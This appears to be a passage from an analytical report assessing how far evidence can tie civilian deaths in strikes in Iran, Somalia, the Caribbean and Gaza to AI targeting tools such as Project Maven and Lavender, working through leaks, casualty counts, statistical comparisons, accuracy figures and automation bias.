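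Level 6 requires knowing whether the school would have survived without Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose that without Maven they could have prepared only 300 of those, chosen at random. The school would then have had a 30 per cent chance of being on the shorter list, leaving a 70 per cent chance that Maven made the difference. But planners don't choose at random, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard navy was a top target. If they would have included the base and its old buildings in the first 300 anyway, Maven didn't affect whether the school was on the list. Even then, staff with more time for each target might have noticed the playground. It is therefore plausible that Maven affected the outcome, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did.

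Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, but a company may improve a product after an accident whether or not the product was to blame. The change does suggest that Maven previously lacked such a check or had a less capable one. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the strike.

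Whether a recommendation that repeats an old label counts as a fault in the data or in the model is a separate question.

### The UN finding and the number of dead

A UN fact-finding mission also concluded that an American strike had hit the school. According to EconoTimes, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". In March, when the evidence pointed to an innocent mistake, Just Security wrote that a war crime would be hard to establish, because war crimes generally require intent. The mission's finding independently supports the conclusion that the United States was responsible. As EconoTimes describes it, the finding does not concern the software, so the level of claim for AI does not change.

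The reported death tolls differ, partly because they count different things.

| Who gave the figure | Reported by | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador | Reuters, 11 March | 150 students |
| NPR | Michigan Public, 12 March | At least 165 civilians, many of them children |
| Iranian officials | The New York Times, 11 March | At least 175, most of them children |
| Iranian state media | Cohen, July | 168 children and 14 adults |
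| Airwars | Associated Press, summer 2026 | 157 identified by name, of whom 123 were children; 157 to 168 in total |
| UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes, October | 157, of whom 123 were children |

Sources disagree about what the number 168 counts. The AP describes it as the total that Iranian state media soon settled on, while Cohen gives it as the number of children alone, which would make the total 182. Iran also turned the number into a symbol. Its football team wore "#168" pins at the World Cup, and its negotiators called themselves "Minab 168".

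Airwars' figure is the easiest to check because it comes from a list of individuals, including 26 school staff and five parents. It is best read as a minimum. The mission's figures are identical, but Airwars and the mission may have worked from the same names, so the two counts may not be fully independent.

### Has the Pentagon published its inquiry?

The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, and there is no sign that it has done so since. A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. On 13 July, more than two dozen senators asked the Pentagon to release the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing.

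In an October letter, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to give a release date by the 26th. Two days after the letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. President Trump has said he doesn't think a conclusive report is possible. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

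On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. This agrees with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision. But he was giving his own assessment, so his remark is not a second source for Maven's role.

### What decided the question of AI's role?

The evidence that Maven recommended the site came from leaks. Open sources identified the missile and most of the dead, traced the building's history, and made it very difficult to keep blaming Iran, but they could not have shown Maven's role. Officials confirmed that AI was in use during the campaign but declined to discuss its part in this strike.

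The leaked account probably gives "reasonable grounds to believe" that Maven recommended the school site. Bloomberg's sources took part in the review, so they should know what it found. In the reply that Erfan quotes, Palantir disputed its responsibility without denying the recommendation, which lends the account modest support.

But there may be less independent evidence than the number of news stories suggests. The New York Times, CNN and Bloomberg all relied on unnamed people who knew about the military's own inquiries. The outlets may have shared some sources, and several sources may have been describing the same draft at different stages. If that draft was wrong about Maven, interviewing more of its readers would not reveal the mistake. The published report would be better evidence, particularly if it included Maven's recommendation and the record behind it.

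Much more is known about Minab than about al-Qaim, probably because of the number of children killed at Minab. Congress kept asking questions, and the inquiry interviewed the people involved and considered whether AI was at fault. Al-Rawi's death led to an ordinary assessment of civilian harm, which did not establish what technology had helped choose the target. Unless the military records this for every strike, outsiders will mostly learn about AI's role in the few attacks that cause a scandal.

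### The boats

Even a long and well-publicised campaign may not reveal whether a single strike can be tied to an AI system. Since September 2025 the American military has been attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accuses of carrying drugs. Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, count at least 81 vessels destroyed.

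For its article *Why won't the Pentagon say if it's using AI*, the newsletter The After-Action Report asked U.S. Southern Command, which runs the campaign, whether Maven or any other AI system had played a part. A spokesperson declined to answer, saying the tools used in active targeting were "non-disclosable".

There is good reason to suspect that Maven was involved. A Palantir product sheet lists Southern Command among the places where the Maven Smart System is deployed, which supports level 3. Cameron Stanley, a former adviser to Southern Command, told Manson that the command had once used Maven to identify a drug-running vessel. A crew boarded that vessel, so the example supports level 4 for seizing boats but not for blowing them up.

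The command's leader, General Francis Donovan, told senators in March 2026 that "only humans" had been involved in a recent targeting process and that "the data was helping us make decisions". Donovan might have said this whether analysts had read the data themselves or Maven had sorted it first. A source told The After-Action Report that Special Operations Command was adamant it had not used Maven in the strikes. That denial is more specific, but it doesn't necessarily cover strikes by other units.

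Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argues that the tempo of the strikes suggests AI was used, but 81 vessels in the 15 months to December is about one every five or six days, which a human staff could probably manage. Her better argument is that finding small boats across a huge area of sea means searching a lot of imagery and radar data, which is the kind of work Maven was designed for.

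The Pentagon's silence, which the newsletter calls telling, is weak evidence because a command that keeps all its targeting methods secret would refuse to answer even if it had not used AI. The military has openly praised Maven's role in Iran, so it is clearly not hiding the system's existence. It may worry about the legal consequences of saying that software helped choose these boats, or it may have nothing to disclose. Outsiders also have much less to examine than they had at Minab, since the published footage comes from the military and most of the wreckage probably sinks.

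## What can patterns across many strikes show?

Even when nobody can say which strikes used AI, investigators can count all the strikes in a campaign and check whether civilian harm changed after the software arrived. The main public attempt at this concerns Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's book, Project Maven's algorithms reached American special forces at the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. In November 2026, Shabibi compared Airwars' records from the two years before and the two years after that month.

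The date has some independent support. In May 2018 an officer working on Maven said publicly that the technology had been in use since December in Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s Big AI Program, Maven, Already Hunts Data in Middle East, Africa* (2018) reported his remarks, which did not mention Somalia.

### Somalia before and after Maven

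The totals below come from *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny. The third row is deaths divided by strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to American forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

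Recorded deaths tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19. If the added strikes are counted at the new rate instead, they account for 46 of the extra deaths and the higher rate accounts for 8. Under both calculations, most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes.

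Deaths per strike is a fragile measure because a few very deadly attacks can dominate it. Eight more deaths in the earlier period, which a single event could have caused, would have made the two rates equal. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) mentions a raid on farms at Bariire in August 2017, in which Somali troops with American advisers reportedly killed nine or ten people. Airwars' database covers ground raids as well as air strikes, but it is unclear whether Shabibi's totals do. If they leave out Bariire, adding ten deaths and one attack would raise the earlier rate to 0.54, slightly above the later one. But the later period had ground raids too, and adding one from January 2018, which reportedly killed up to six people at an Islamic school, would raise the later rate to 0.55.

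The share of strikes that harmed anyone is a more robust measure, because each strike counts once however many people it killed. The published fractions are consistent with 9 harmful strikes out of 64 (14 per cent) before Maven and 31 out of 153 (20 per cent) afterwards. The later count could be slightly higher, since 31 is the smallest whole number that exceeds one-fifth of 153.

Suppose the risk that a strike would harm civilians never changed. The best estimate of that risk would be 40 harmful strikes out of 217, or 18.4 per cent. Two samples of 64 and 153 strikes would still differ by luck, and the standard error measures how much they typically would:

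standard error = √(0.184 × 0.816 × (1/64 + 1/153)) ≈ 0.058

The two shares differ by 0.062, or about 1.1 standard errors (z = 1.1). If the risk never changed, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 28 per cent of the time. The usual threshold is 5 per cent, or a z of about 2. The gap would have reached that threshold if the later period had included about 41 harmful strikes, or more than one in four.

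This does not show that the risk stayed the same. The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so the true risk might have doubled. The uncertainty is probably wider than that, because the test assumes that strikes are independent of each other, and strikes in the same battle are not.

### What else changed in 2017?

Even a clear increase in harm would not show that Maven caused it, because something else that changed at about the same time, called a confounder, could explain the increase. In Somalia, the most important confounder is a change in the targeting rules.

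The War Horse reported that under President Obama, American forces had to confirm a target's identity and ensure that a strike would not hurt bystanders. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which gave commanders more freedom. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa until that June, told The Intercept (2019) that the burden of proof "changed dramatically" and that the command then carried out strikes it would not have carried out before. Amnesty International concluded that the looser rules had led to mistakes and misidentification, though Africa Command rejected its findings, as The Intercept reported.

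A rule change like this should produce both more strikes and a larger share of strikes that harm civilians, which is what Shabibi found. Its timing also fits better than Maven's. The military counted 14 strikes in 2016, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) gives 35 for 2017. The largest jump therefore came in 2017, and Maven was there for at most the last month of that year. The official totals rose from 49 in 2016–2017 to 110 in 2018–2019, about as much as Airwars' did, so the growth in strikes is not a product of Airwars' methods.

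Shabibi cites the rule change and two other confounders: officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more extensively. He writes that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI.

Airwars could make a better comparison with its existing records. About eight months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, so researchers could compare those months with 2018, when the rules were equally loose and Maven had arrived. But those months contain at most a few dozen strikes, so one or two more or fewer harmful strikes would change the result.

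Shabibi is more confident that there is no evidence AI reduced harm. That fairly describes these figures, but they don't rule out a reduction either. For example, if the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes to 25 per cent, Maven would have brought it down to 20.

Software like this may protect some civilians. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, describes American forces about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in under a second. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, proposes using detection software this way, to warn staff when someone new enters the target area. But software that finds people faster can also find more people to attack,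 so nobody can work out the overall effect from the technology alone.

Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them, and that the American military was now better prepared to win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. The statement describes the product's purpose and does not address the Somali figures. Palantir may have little to say about them, because it began working on a platform for Maven only in 2018, after the first algorithms had arrived in Somalia.

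### How many strikes used Maven at all?

The study compares strikes before and after Maven's arrival, which may be very different from comparing strikes with and without Maven. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, recounts from Manson's book that the special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it. Later, with a contractor's help, they found that it could sometimes be useful for detecting people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong.

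The early version also did not process video from the drones that carry missiles. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) describes it working on video from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. The team planned to add the larger, armed Predator and Reaper drones by the following summer, so for at least the first half of 2018 the software may have played no part in many of the strikes that the study counts as coming after its arrival.

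Suppose Maven contributed to a fifth of the 153 strikes, about 31, and the other 122 had the old 14 per cent risk of causing harm. Those 122 would produce about 17 harmful strikes, leaving 14 among the 31 that used Maven. Maven would have to more than triple a strike's risk of causing harm to explain the whole increase. That is hard to believe, because the software mostly drew boxes on a video screen.

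The same dilution could hide a real danger. If Maven doubled the risk of harm in a fifth of the strikes, the overall share of harmful strikes would rise only from 14 to 17 per cent, an increase too small to detect in a sample of this size.

### Deaths that nobody records

All of these figures are minimums. A civilian death enters Airwars' database only if news of it reaches a journalist or a social media page and a researcher finds the report. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that the strikes mainly target, controls much of rural Somalia, so reporters can rarely go there.

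The official record is even sparser. In early 2020 Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths in more than a decade of attacks, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. A study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School found that the command had assessed 37 reports of civilian casualties in Somalia and Libya between 2016 and 2019 without interviewing any civilian witnesses. The *U.S. Africa Command Quarterly Civilian Harm Assessment Report* attributes such gaps instead to outsiders' lack of access to classified information and to the military's practice of not counting civilians who have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities.

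A constant undercount would barely affect a before-and-after comparison. If Airwars missed half of the harmful strikes in both periods, the true shares would be about 28 and 41 per cent, and the second would still be nearly one and a half times the first. But the comparison fails if the undercount changes. Suppose 28 per cent of strikes harmed civilians in both periods, but researchers learned of half of the harmful strikes in the first period and 72 per cent in the second. They would record an apparent rise from 14 to 20 per cent, the same figures as in Somalia.

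Outsiders were probably paying more attention in the later period. Airwars took over the Somali data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in 2019 and added many local sources. Amnesty's researchers interviewed about 150 people and found credible evidence that five strikes between April 2017 and December 2018 killed 14 civilians. As Amnesty prepared to publish, Africa Command began to mention reports of civilian casualties in its press releases, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*.

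Airwars also reworked the older records and counted 40 per cent more acknowledged American attacks than the Bureau had. This should have narrowed the gap between the periods but probably did not close it, because anyone searching in 2019 for reports from early 2016 would find that some posts had been deleted and some websites no longer existed.

Other gaps in the data would make the true increase larger. Local people have less reason to report a strike that harms no civilians, so it may never reach the database if the military doesn't disclose it either. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* notes that the CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes, and that Africa Command "now" declares almost all its air strikes, which implies that it once declared fewer. If the earlier period had 16 unrecorded strikes that harmed no civilians, the true share that did harm civilians would be 9 in 80, or 11 per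 cent, and the later rise would be steeper.

Researchers can also overcount. Africa Command accuses al-Shabaab of circulating old or doctored footage and of pressing people to make false claims. Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, criticised Airwars for inferring American involvement, in more recent entries, from the Somali government's mention of "international partners". Several foreign forces now carry out strikes in Somalia, so some of those attacks were probably not American.

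The results also depend on which claims the study includes. Its two minimums add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' page on Somalia gives a minimum of 91 for all of 2007 to 2025, counting only incidents it grades "confirmed" or "fair". The study therefore probably includes claims with weaker grades. That is reasonable if it treats both periods alike, but weakly sourced claims are the most likely to increase when more people start looking for them.

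The problem is worse for the current campaign in Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025. Anyone comparing the 2026 strikes with those of 2019 has to account for that change before drawing conclusions about the software.

### What would a convincing comparison need?

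Researchers would need a list of all strikes, showing for each one whether a Maven detection had contributed to the choice of target. They would also need to know the rules in force, the rank of the officer who approved the strike, the weapon, whether staff had planned the attack in advance, and how many people lived nearby. Ideally, the people judging whether a strike had harmed civilians would not know whether it had used Maven. Central Command's answers about the al-Qaim strike suggest that records of Maven's contribution, the most important information on the list, may not exist.

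Maven's gradual introduction could then help researchers isolate its effect. The Pentagon team started with 10 sites and planned to reach 30 by the middle of 2018, so for some months similar units worked with and without the software. Researchers could compare how the share of harmful strikes changed in the two groups over the same months. Suppose it rose from 14 to 20 per cent at sites with Maven, and from 14 to 19 per cent at sites without it. Whatever caused the five-point rise at the sites without Maven, such as looser rules, probably affected the others too, so only the remaining point could be Maven's effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without Maven, which would be doubtful if the Pentagon had sent the software to its busiest units first.

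They would also need many more strikes. A simple comparison needs about 600 strikes with the software and 600 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 14 to 20 per cent. Airwars counts only 302 acknowledged American attacks in Somalia over 18 years.

The war on Iran had more than enough strikes to study, but if Maven supported almost all of the 13,500, as Hudson reports, there are hardly any strikes without it to compare them with. Researchers could still look for differences in how much staff relied on Maven, for example by comparing targets it proposed with targets analysts had listed years earlier, but only the Pentagon has the data for that.

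### Does a fast pace of strikes mean AI?

Shabibi notes that the growth in strikes in Somalia is consistent with Maven's purpose, which was to find more targets and attack them sooner. Strike counts from the following years make Maven a less likely explanation. *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026) counts only 48 American strikes in Somalia during President Biden's four years, or about 12 a year, even though Maven improved and spread through the military over that period. In Trump's second term the number reached at least 207 by July 2026, after another loosening of the rules in early 2025, which Airwars also records. The pace of strikes has followed the president's policy much more closely than changes in the software, though better software may make a policy of frequent strikes easier to carry out.

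People make the same inference about Gaza and Iran, where the numbers are far larger. They usually argue that no human staff could have produced so many targets so quickly. Investigators can check this claim about capacity with simple arithmetic, because an army can attack no more targets than it had ready at the start plus those it has added since.

The Israeli army attacked 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first five weeks of the war, but reportedly had fewer than 5,000 approved targets two days in. It must have added more than 10,000 in about 33 days, or roughly 300 a day, unless the total counts some targets more than once.

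The pace alone is weak evidence of AI, because a human staff could match it. If an analyst spends an hour on each target and works ten hours a day, 30 analysts can prepare 300 targets a day. A looser definition of a target can make the work much faster. Once commanders allow attacks on junior members of Hamas in their homes, every known member with a known address becomes a potential target, and a clerk with a spreadsheet could list thousands of them in an afternoon.

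In Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called the war the first large operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). His company sells the software, so he has an obvious interest in describing the war that way. Human planners would produce the same pattern if they spent years compiling a list and then attacked as much of it as possible at once. The United States had been listing targets in Iran for decades, and the limit on the first day may have been the supply of aircraft and missiles.

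One official's estimate unintentionally supports this alternative. *Point, click, destroy* reports that someone at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency claimed language models had made targeting five times faster, allowing America to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. Taken literally, this means America could already manage about 1,000 a day without language models, close to the number it hit on the first day. The older parts of Maven may have helped it reach even that pace, so the estimate is evidence only about the effect of language models such as Claude.

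The time between a target's first appearance and the attack on it is a more useful measure than the total. Investigators could sometimes estimate this delay from videos and frequent satellite images. A military couldn't strike hundreds of mobile launchers within minutes of their arrival by relying on a list compiled years earlier. Human drone crews can also attack within minutes, so a single quick strike would be weak evidence that software was involved. Many quick strikes on the same day, over a wide area, would be harder to explain without software, especially if the military had only a few crews watching.

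### What the dead and the ruins can show

The other common inference starts from who died and what the bombs hit, but this evidence barely changes the odds that AI was used (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). If officers are right that software tracked suspected militants to their family homes, we would expect many strikes on houses and many deaths within the same families. We would expect the same pattern from any policy of attacking men at home, whoever drew up the list. The United Nations figures on families in Gaza fit this pattern well, with an average of between four and five deaths per family.

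The share of men among the dead, which some people also use to judge whether an army is aiming at fighters, is a poor guide when the targets are homes. They reason that most fighters are men, so bombs that fall at random should kill men roughly in proportion to their number in the population, while accurate attacks on fighters should kill a larger share of men. But suppose each house contains two men, two women and three children, and a bomb kills everyone inside. Men will make up 2 in 7 of the dead, or 29 per cent, whether every house belongs to a militant or software has confused every militant with an innocent neighbour, so the figure can't be used to check the accuracy of the target list.

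When armies strike vehicles or groups of people outdoors, men usually make up a larger share of the dead, but that share is just as hard to interpret. The incidents in Somalia that Airwars grades as "confirmed" or "fair" include at least 91 civilian deaths, of which 25 were children and 14 were women. The other 52, or 57 per cent, were men or people whose age or sex nobody recorded. A program that scored people by their contacts with known militants could produce such a figure because it would flag mostly men, but the figure could also arise because men are more often on the road.

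A rule made by people could also produce such a pattern. Bolduc told The Intercept that all men of military age counted as legitimate targets if American forces saw them with suspected al-Shabaab members in places the United States considered sympathetic to the group. Africa Command disputed this but would not explain its actual standards. The command's internal assessment of an August 2018 strike, which The Intercept obtained, gives his account some support. The command had said the strike killed four "terrorists", but the assessment judged that only two of the four men in the vehicle were armed and that three were associated with al-Shabaab.

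Such a rule would also affect how the military counts the dead. Africa Command first reported that a strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018 had killed five terrorists and no civilians. A year later it admitted that two of the dead were a woman and a child. Airwars also records an allegation that two of the men killed were civilians, which the command has not accepted. If the command classifies men as fighters by default, its figures for civilian deaths will include few men, however many civilian men its strikes have killed.

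## What can be inferred about how the model itself behaved?

Suppose investigators proved that the air force's program had proposed the garage as a target, and that the garage was an ordinary repair business. That would reach level 5, but they still wouldn't know whether the program had gone wrong, because several different faults would have left the same crater and two bodies.

| Fault | What happened at the garage | Record that would show it |
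|---|---|---|
| Stale input data | A two-year-old entry listed the building as a militia depot | A dated copy of the data the program received |
| Wrong model output | The data was current, but the program labelled repair traffic as rocket deliveries | The output and the model version, ideally rerun on the same data |
| Threshold set too low | The program gave the garage a low score, and staff had decided to accept low scores that week | The score, and the threshold in force that day |
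| Hurried human review | The file included bills to ordinary customers, but the officer never opened them | The reviewer's log, with times and the pages viewed |
| Permissive rule | Commanders allowed attacks on any business that served militiamen | The order |
| Weapon that missed | The officer had approved a strike on the warehouse next door | The approved coordinates and the weapon's flight data |

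Outsiders can sometimes rule out a miss. In Minab, a miss was unlikely because the school was hit precisely and was on an American target list. The records that would reveal the other faults are nearly always held by the military. Faults can also combine. In the leaked account of Minab, the software passed on an old label and staff trusted its recommendation too much, so it could be fair to say that both the AI and people failed.

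The officers who described Lavender gave several explanations for strikes on houses with no militant inside. According to Abraham, the program sometimes marked a man who shared a militant's name and nickname. Sometimes a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force bombed whoever was carrying it. In another case, officers knew a target was home at 8 p.m., but the bomb fell at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building.

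B., one of the officers, said most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that had changed hands. But Lavender may have scored the original owner correctly, in which case the fault was in the data linking phone numbers to people. Even a witness who used the system every day can blame the model for an error when the model worked as designed.

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) similarly distinguishes two kinds of error. Software can malfunction and mark someone who doesn't have the features it was looking for. It can also work as designed and still mark a civilian, because features such as changing phones often are only loosely connected with belonging to an armed group. The garage owner really did call militiamen, so a program that gave him a high score for this would have followed its design, and an engineer would find no bug.

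### What does 90 per cent accuracy mean?

The best-known figure for any targeting model is Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy. It could mean two very different things.

An accuracy figure of 90 per cent for Lavender could mean that 90 per cent of the people it marked were members of an armed group. In that case, of the 37,000 people it marked at its peak, 33,300 would have been members and 3,700 would not.

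It could also mean that Lavender correctly classified 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of everyone else. Suppose Gaza had 1.1 million adults, of whom 35,000 were members. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates from the reporting.

| | Members | Non-members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 31,500 | 106,500 | 138,000 |
| Not marked | 3,500 | 958,500 | 962,000 |
| Total | 35,000 | 1,065,000 | 1,100,000 |

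Only 31,500 of the 138,000 marked people, or 23 per cent, would be members. The program would wrongly mark only one non-member in ten, but there are so many non-members that they would make up most of the list.

The reporting supports the first meaning. Abraham's sources said that staff took a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The *Guardian*'s version, which the AI Incident Database has copied, says only that the unit sampled and cross-checked the program's "predictions", which could include people it had cleared. A Lieber Institute analysis also seems to assume the first meaning when it infers that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

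Applying the 90 per cent figure to all 37,000 people is still risky, because nobody has reported what threshold staff were using when they checked the sample. Each time they lowered the threshold, the list grew, and the program rated the added people as less likely to be members than those already on it. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when staff checked it, and 90 per cent were right. If they then lowered the threshold and added 17,000 people, of whom 60 per cent were members, the share of members on the whole list would fall to 76 per cent. About 8,800 people would be on it by mistake, rather than the 3,700 implied by the 90 per cent figure.

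The illustrative population of 35,000 members gives another reason to doubt the 90 per cent figure. If 33,300 of them were on the list, Lavender had found 95 per cent of all the members in Gaza, which would be an extraordinary result for a program that relied on clues such as phone contacts and changes of address. Either there were many more members, or the list at its peak was less than 90 per cent correct.

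The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. "Affiliated with Hamas" is broader than "a member of its military wing", and one source complained that the boundary was vague. The checkers may also have compared Lavender's classifications with the same kind of phone data that produced them, in which case they would have repeated some of its mistakes. Sample size is a smaller problem, because if staff checked 300 people, chance would probably have shifted the result by no more than three or four percentage points.

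Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or another tool based on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning", which may explain why such checks are difficult. A program of this kind learns from a list of suspected militants and a much larger group of unlabelled people. It has no list of confirmed civilians, so staff can't easily measure how often it marks a civilian as a militant. They have to investigate the marked people individually, although the program was meant to save them that work.

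The IDF, which denies using such a system, has published no accuracy figure of its own.

### The closest thing to evidence about a model

Part of the Lavender testimony bears on how the model behaved. The source who had worked with its training team expected that labelling civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data would make the program more likely to select civilians with similar communications. B. separately said that when staff defined an operative more broadly, the program began returning "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

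The two accounts fit together, because one man described a cause and the other described the effect it should have. But B. blamed the lower threshold, which could have produced the same result without any fault in the training data. A civil defence worker might phone militants in an ordinary week and get a middling score for that reason alone. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to retrain the model without the disputed labels and see whether the same people still scored highly. The testimony is a reasonable basis for suspecting a particular flaw, but it doesn't establish level 7.

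### Project Maven's numbers

The published accuracy figures for Project Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week after combat trials began, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. But according to Katrina Manson's account of its early use, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

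Both could be true of the same software. Suppose a drone's video shows 100 vehicles. The software marks 80 of them, but it also marks 100 rocks and shadows as vehicles. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but 100 of its 180 detections, or 56 per cent, are wrong. An engineer might report the first figure, while an operator who has to check every detection would remember the second. Neither source specifies its measure, so this is only one possible explanation. Another is that the software did worse once the trials became routine.

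Performance figures depend on the conditions as well as the measure used. Maven's reported drop below 30 per cent applies to deserts where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, and Airwars adds that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder the system. A figure from one place is therefore weak evidence of performance in another, and an average across places would not describe performance in any particular one.

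The figures also go out of date. In May 2025, according to Defense One (2025), the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) said that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, partly because of continuous work on the models. This figure measures speed and is unrelated to the earlier one for accuracy. If the NGA keeps changing the models, the early results from Somalia are poor evidence of how Maven performed over Iran in 2026.

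Better figures probably exist. MeriTalk reports that the NGA has created formal evaluation criteria and a standard "model card", a document that typically sets out what a model is for and how well it did in tests. The agency has accredited one of Maven's models under this scheme. The NGA's public page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, credits Maven with "high accuracy", which could refer to either measure. A model card would be much more useful to an investigator, but it would describe performance on test images, so the investigator would still need to know whether those images resembled the place where the bomb fell.

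### Why harmful strikes can't give an error rate

Investigators can't work out an error rate independently of the military's figures by counting wrongful strikes, because that count gives them only part of the numerator and not the denominator.

In the table below, two invented air forces each use a program that proposes 1,000 targets. Staff reject only wrong proposals and strike every target they don't reject.

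| | Air force A | Air force B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 300 | 20 |
| Wrong proposals that staff reject | 280 | 0 |
| Wrongful strikes | 20 | 20 |
| Program's error rate | 30 per cent | 2 per cent |

Two air forces could each carry out 20 wrongful strikes even if air force A has a bad program and careful staff, while air force B has a much better program and staff who may not be reading the files at all. An outsider who documented every wrongful strike would find 20 in each case, and could not tell from that count which program was better.

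Rejecting targets is a large part of targeting as the military describes it, but a rejected target leaves no strike damage to photograph. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Army leaders want units to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions", and Airwars quotes the NGA's head describing these decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets". Airwars presents this as an existing capability, at 1,000 decisions an hour, but Breaking Defense describes it as a goal.

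Militants whom the program misses are just as hard to see from outside, and they matter because fewer false alarms usually mean more misses. Wolf gives an example in which 99 per cent of the people who show every suspicious feature are genuine targets, but only half of all genuine targets show every feature. A military that attacked only those people would make very few mistakes but would miss half the militants. If it lowered the threshold to find the rest, it would kill more civilians, even though the model had not changed. Outsiders who noticed the rise in deaths might easily conclude that the software had got worse.

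Even the wrongful strikes are hard to count. Casualty recorders can establish that a bomb killed seven people in a house and that all of them were civilians, but they can't tell whether the program had marked one of the seven or a militant who had gone out. If one of the dead was a militant, the program may still have marked someone else.

The military may not know the error rate either. Abraham's sources said the army stopped checking whether strikes on junior targets had killed the right person. RUSI points out that a model without this kind of feedback keeps repeating its mistakes, and may get worse as conditions change. If the sources are right, the best surviving estimate of Lavender's error rate comes from the sample taken early in the war.

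Even a true error rate would not show whether people would have done better. During the withdrawal from Kabul, American forces killed ten civilians in a drone strike that did not use Maven. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. This is a guess about what the software would have detected and what the crew would then have done. The military could test the first part by running Maven on the video from that day, but it could only speculate about the second.

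Wolf notes that software doesn't inherently produce more false positives than people do. To find out which produces more, researchers would need to give both the same cases, including buildings that should not be targeted. Comparing a war fought with software to an earlier one fought without it would introduce confounders, such as the looser rules that made the figures from Somalia hard to interpret.

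### Do people simply accept what the machine proposes?

Staff can make a model look better than it is by catching its errors, or make its errors deadlier by approving them. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Human Rights Watch cites studies, some on military uses, in which people kept relying on automated outputs despite contradictory information.

Manson's book provides vivid recent evidence from a real targeting cell, where an officer describes agreeing with the algorithm by repeating "Accept. Accept. Accept." Manson also told GZERO Media (2026) about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. The officer and the targeter are probably the same man, so the two accounts should count as one witness.

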